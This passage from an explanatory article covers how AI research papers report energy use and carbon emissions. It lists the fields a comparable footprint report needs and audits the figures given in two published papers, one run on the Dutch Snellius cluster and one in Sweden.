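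Companies have good reason to keep energy use secret, because it can reveal the size of a training run. On Google's v5p chips, 10^18 operations take about 1.65 kWh. If a developer reported using 165 million kWh for a run on those chips, competitors could work out that it took about 10^26 operations. Disclosing energy use only to regulators avoids this and still allows some accountability, but it doesn't help others compare footprints. The Green Software Foundation criticises the AI Act for limiting disclosure in this way, and for leaving out emissions and hardware manufacturing. Annual totals across many models would reveal less about any single run. University researchers seldom need to keep this information secret.

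Tracking tools let authors report their footprint with little effort, except when they use shared clusters or models behind an API. Hershcovich and colleagues designed a short "climate performance model card" for researchers with limited information about their hardware.

Single numbers can also mislead. McGinness and colleagues report a total of 2.49 kg at the top of their paper, although they used several closed models whose energy use outsiders can't measure. They recommend assuming 50 billion active parameters for the largest closed models, and say this gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, Pachot and Petit (2026) argue that refusing to estimate leaves only unsupported claims, and that estimates should come with a low and a high value. Yet their table gives 2.9922 watt-hours for a request to Claude Opus 4.1. That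 figure is scaled up from Google's median prompt, so it can't be that precise.

Companies can also use a low carbon figure as advertising. Hershcovich and colleagues warn of greenwashing, in which a company bases a green claim on one narrow measure and ignores the rest. This risk is a good reason to publish the figures behind a carbon total, rather than the total alone or nothing at all.

### The fields a comparable report needs

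Two footprints are comparable only if both reports give the following:

- energy in kWh, how the authors measured or estimated it, and which parts of the machine it covers
- the chip model, the number of chips and the hours the job reserved them
- the PUE, and whether it is the building's own, a national average or a tool's default
- the place and dates of the runs
- the carbon intensity, its source and year, and whether it is average or marginal
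- the accounting method, location-based or market-based
- the stages included, with failed runs, and whether the total covers hardware manufacturing

The last field is the easiest to overlook. In *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications*, Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to log every experiment from the start instead of reconstructing the total afterwards.

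### One published paper, filled in

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study of how language models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. Their paper, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reports 18.39 kg of CO2e for the work, which they ran on the Dutch supercomputer Snellius, and gives far more detail than most papers.

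| Field | What the paper gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 52.80 kWh, from the cluster's usage statistics | which parts of the server this covers |
| Hardware and hours | one H100 and eight processor cores, 129 hours | an explanation for 31.5 of the hours |
| PUE | 1.3, the Dutch average for 2024 | the building's own PUE |
| Place and dates | Snellius, the Netherlands | the dates |
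| Carbon intensity | 268 g/kWh, from Our World in Data | the year of the figure |
| Accounting method | a grid figure, so in effect location-based | any clean power purchases |
| Stages | 57 hours for the results, 40.5 for tests and failed runs | the energy of each, and hardware manufacturing |

The arithmetic is right: 52.80 × 1.3 × 0.268 = 18.396 kg, which rounds to 18.40. But the hours don't add up, because the final runs, tests and failures come to 97.5 hours, while the total running time is 129. If the 52.80 kWh covers all 129 hours, the average draw was 409 watts, and if it covers only 97.5, it was 542 watts. An H100 could plausibly draw either, so the power draw doesn't show which hours the 52.80 kWh covers.

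The other gaps matter more. If the 52.80 kWh covers only the GPU, the server factor of 1.74 would raise the footprint to 32 kg. If the building's PUE were 1.1 instead of 1.3, the footprint would fall to 15.6 kg. Manufacturing the hardware would add 0.7 kg at the A100 rate from earlier, or 3 kg at the rate for the Kuma cluster. The experiment could therefore have emitted between about 16 and 35 kg by location-based accounting. Counting only the final runs would cut the published total to about 8 kg, assuming the power was the same throughout.

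*Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026), a paper in favour of training on less data, shows why emissions need to be reported with the energy used. Its main experiments ran for 114 hours and used 71 kWh according to Carbontracker, which comes to 2.56 kg of emissions at Sweden's 2024 average of 36 g/kWh. The paper's environmental statement gives the source of that average and notes that the total excludes the unknown emissions from using ChatGPT. It doesn't give a PUE, but Carbontracker normally includes one in its energy figure.

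The Dutch experiment had seven times the emissions of the Swedish one, even though it used slightly less energy with PUE included (68.6 kWh compared with 71 kWh).
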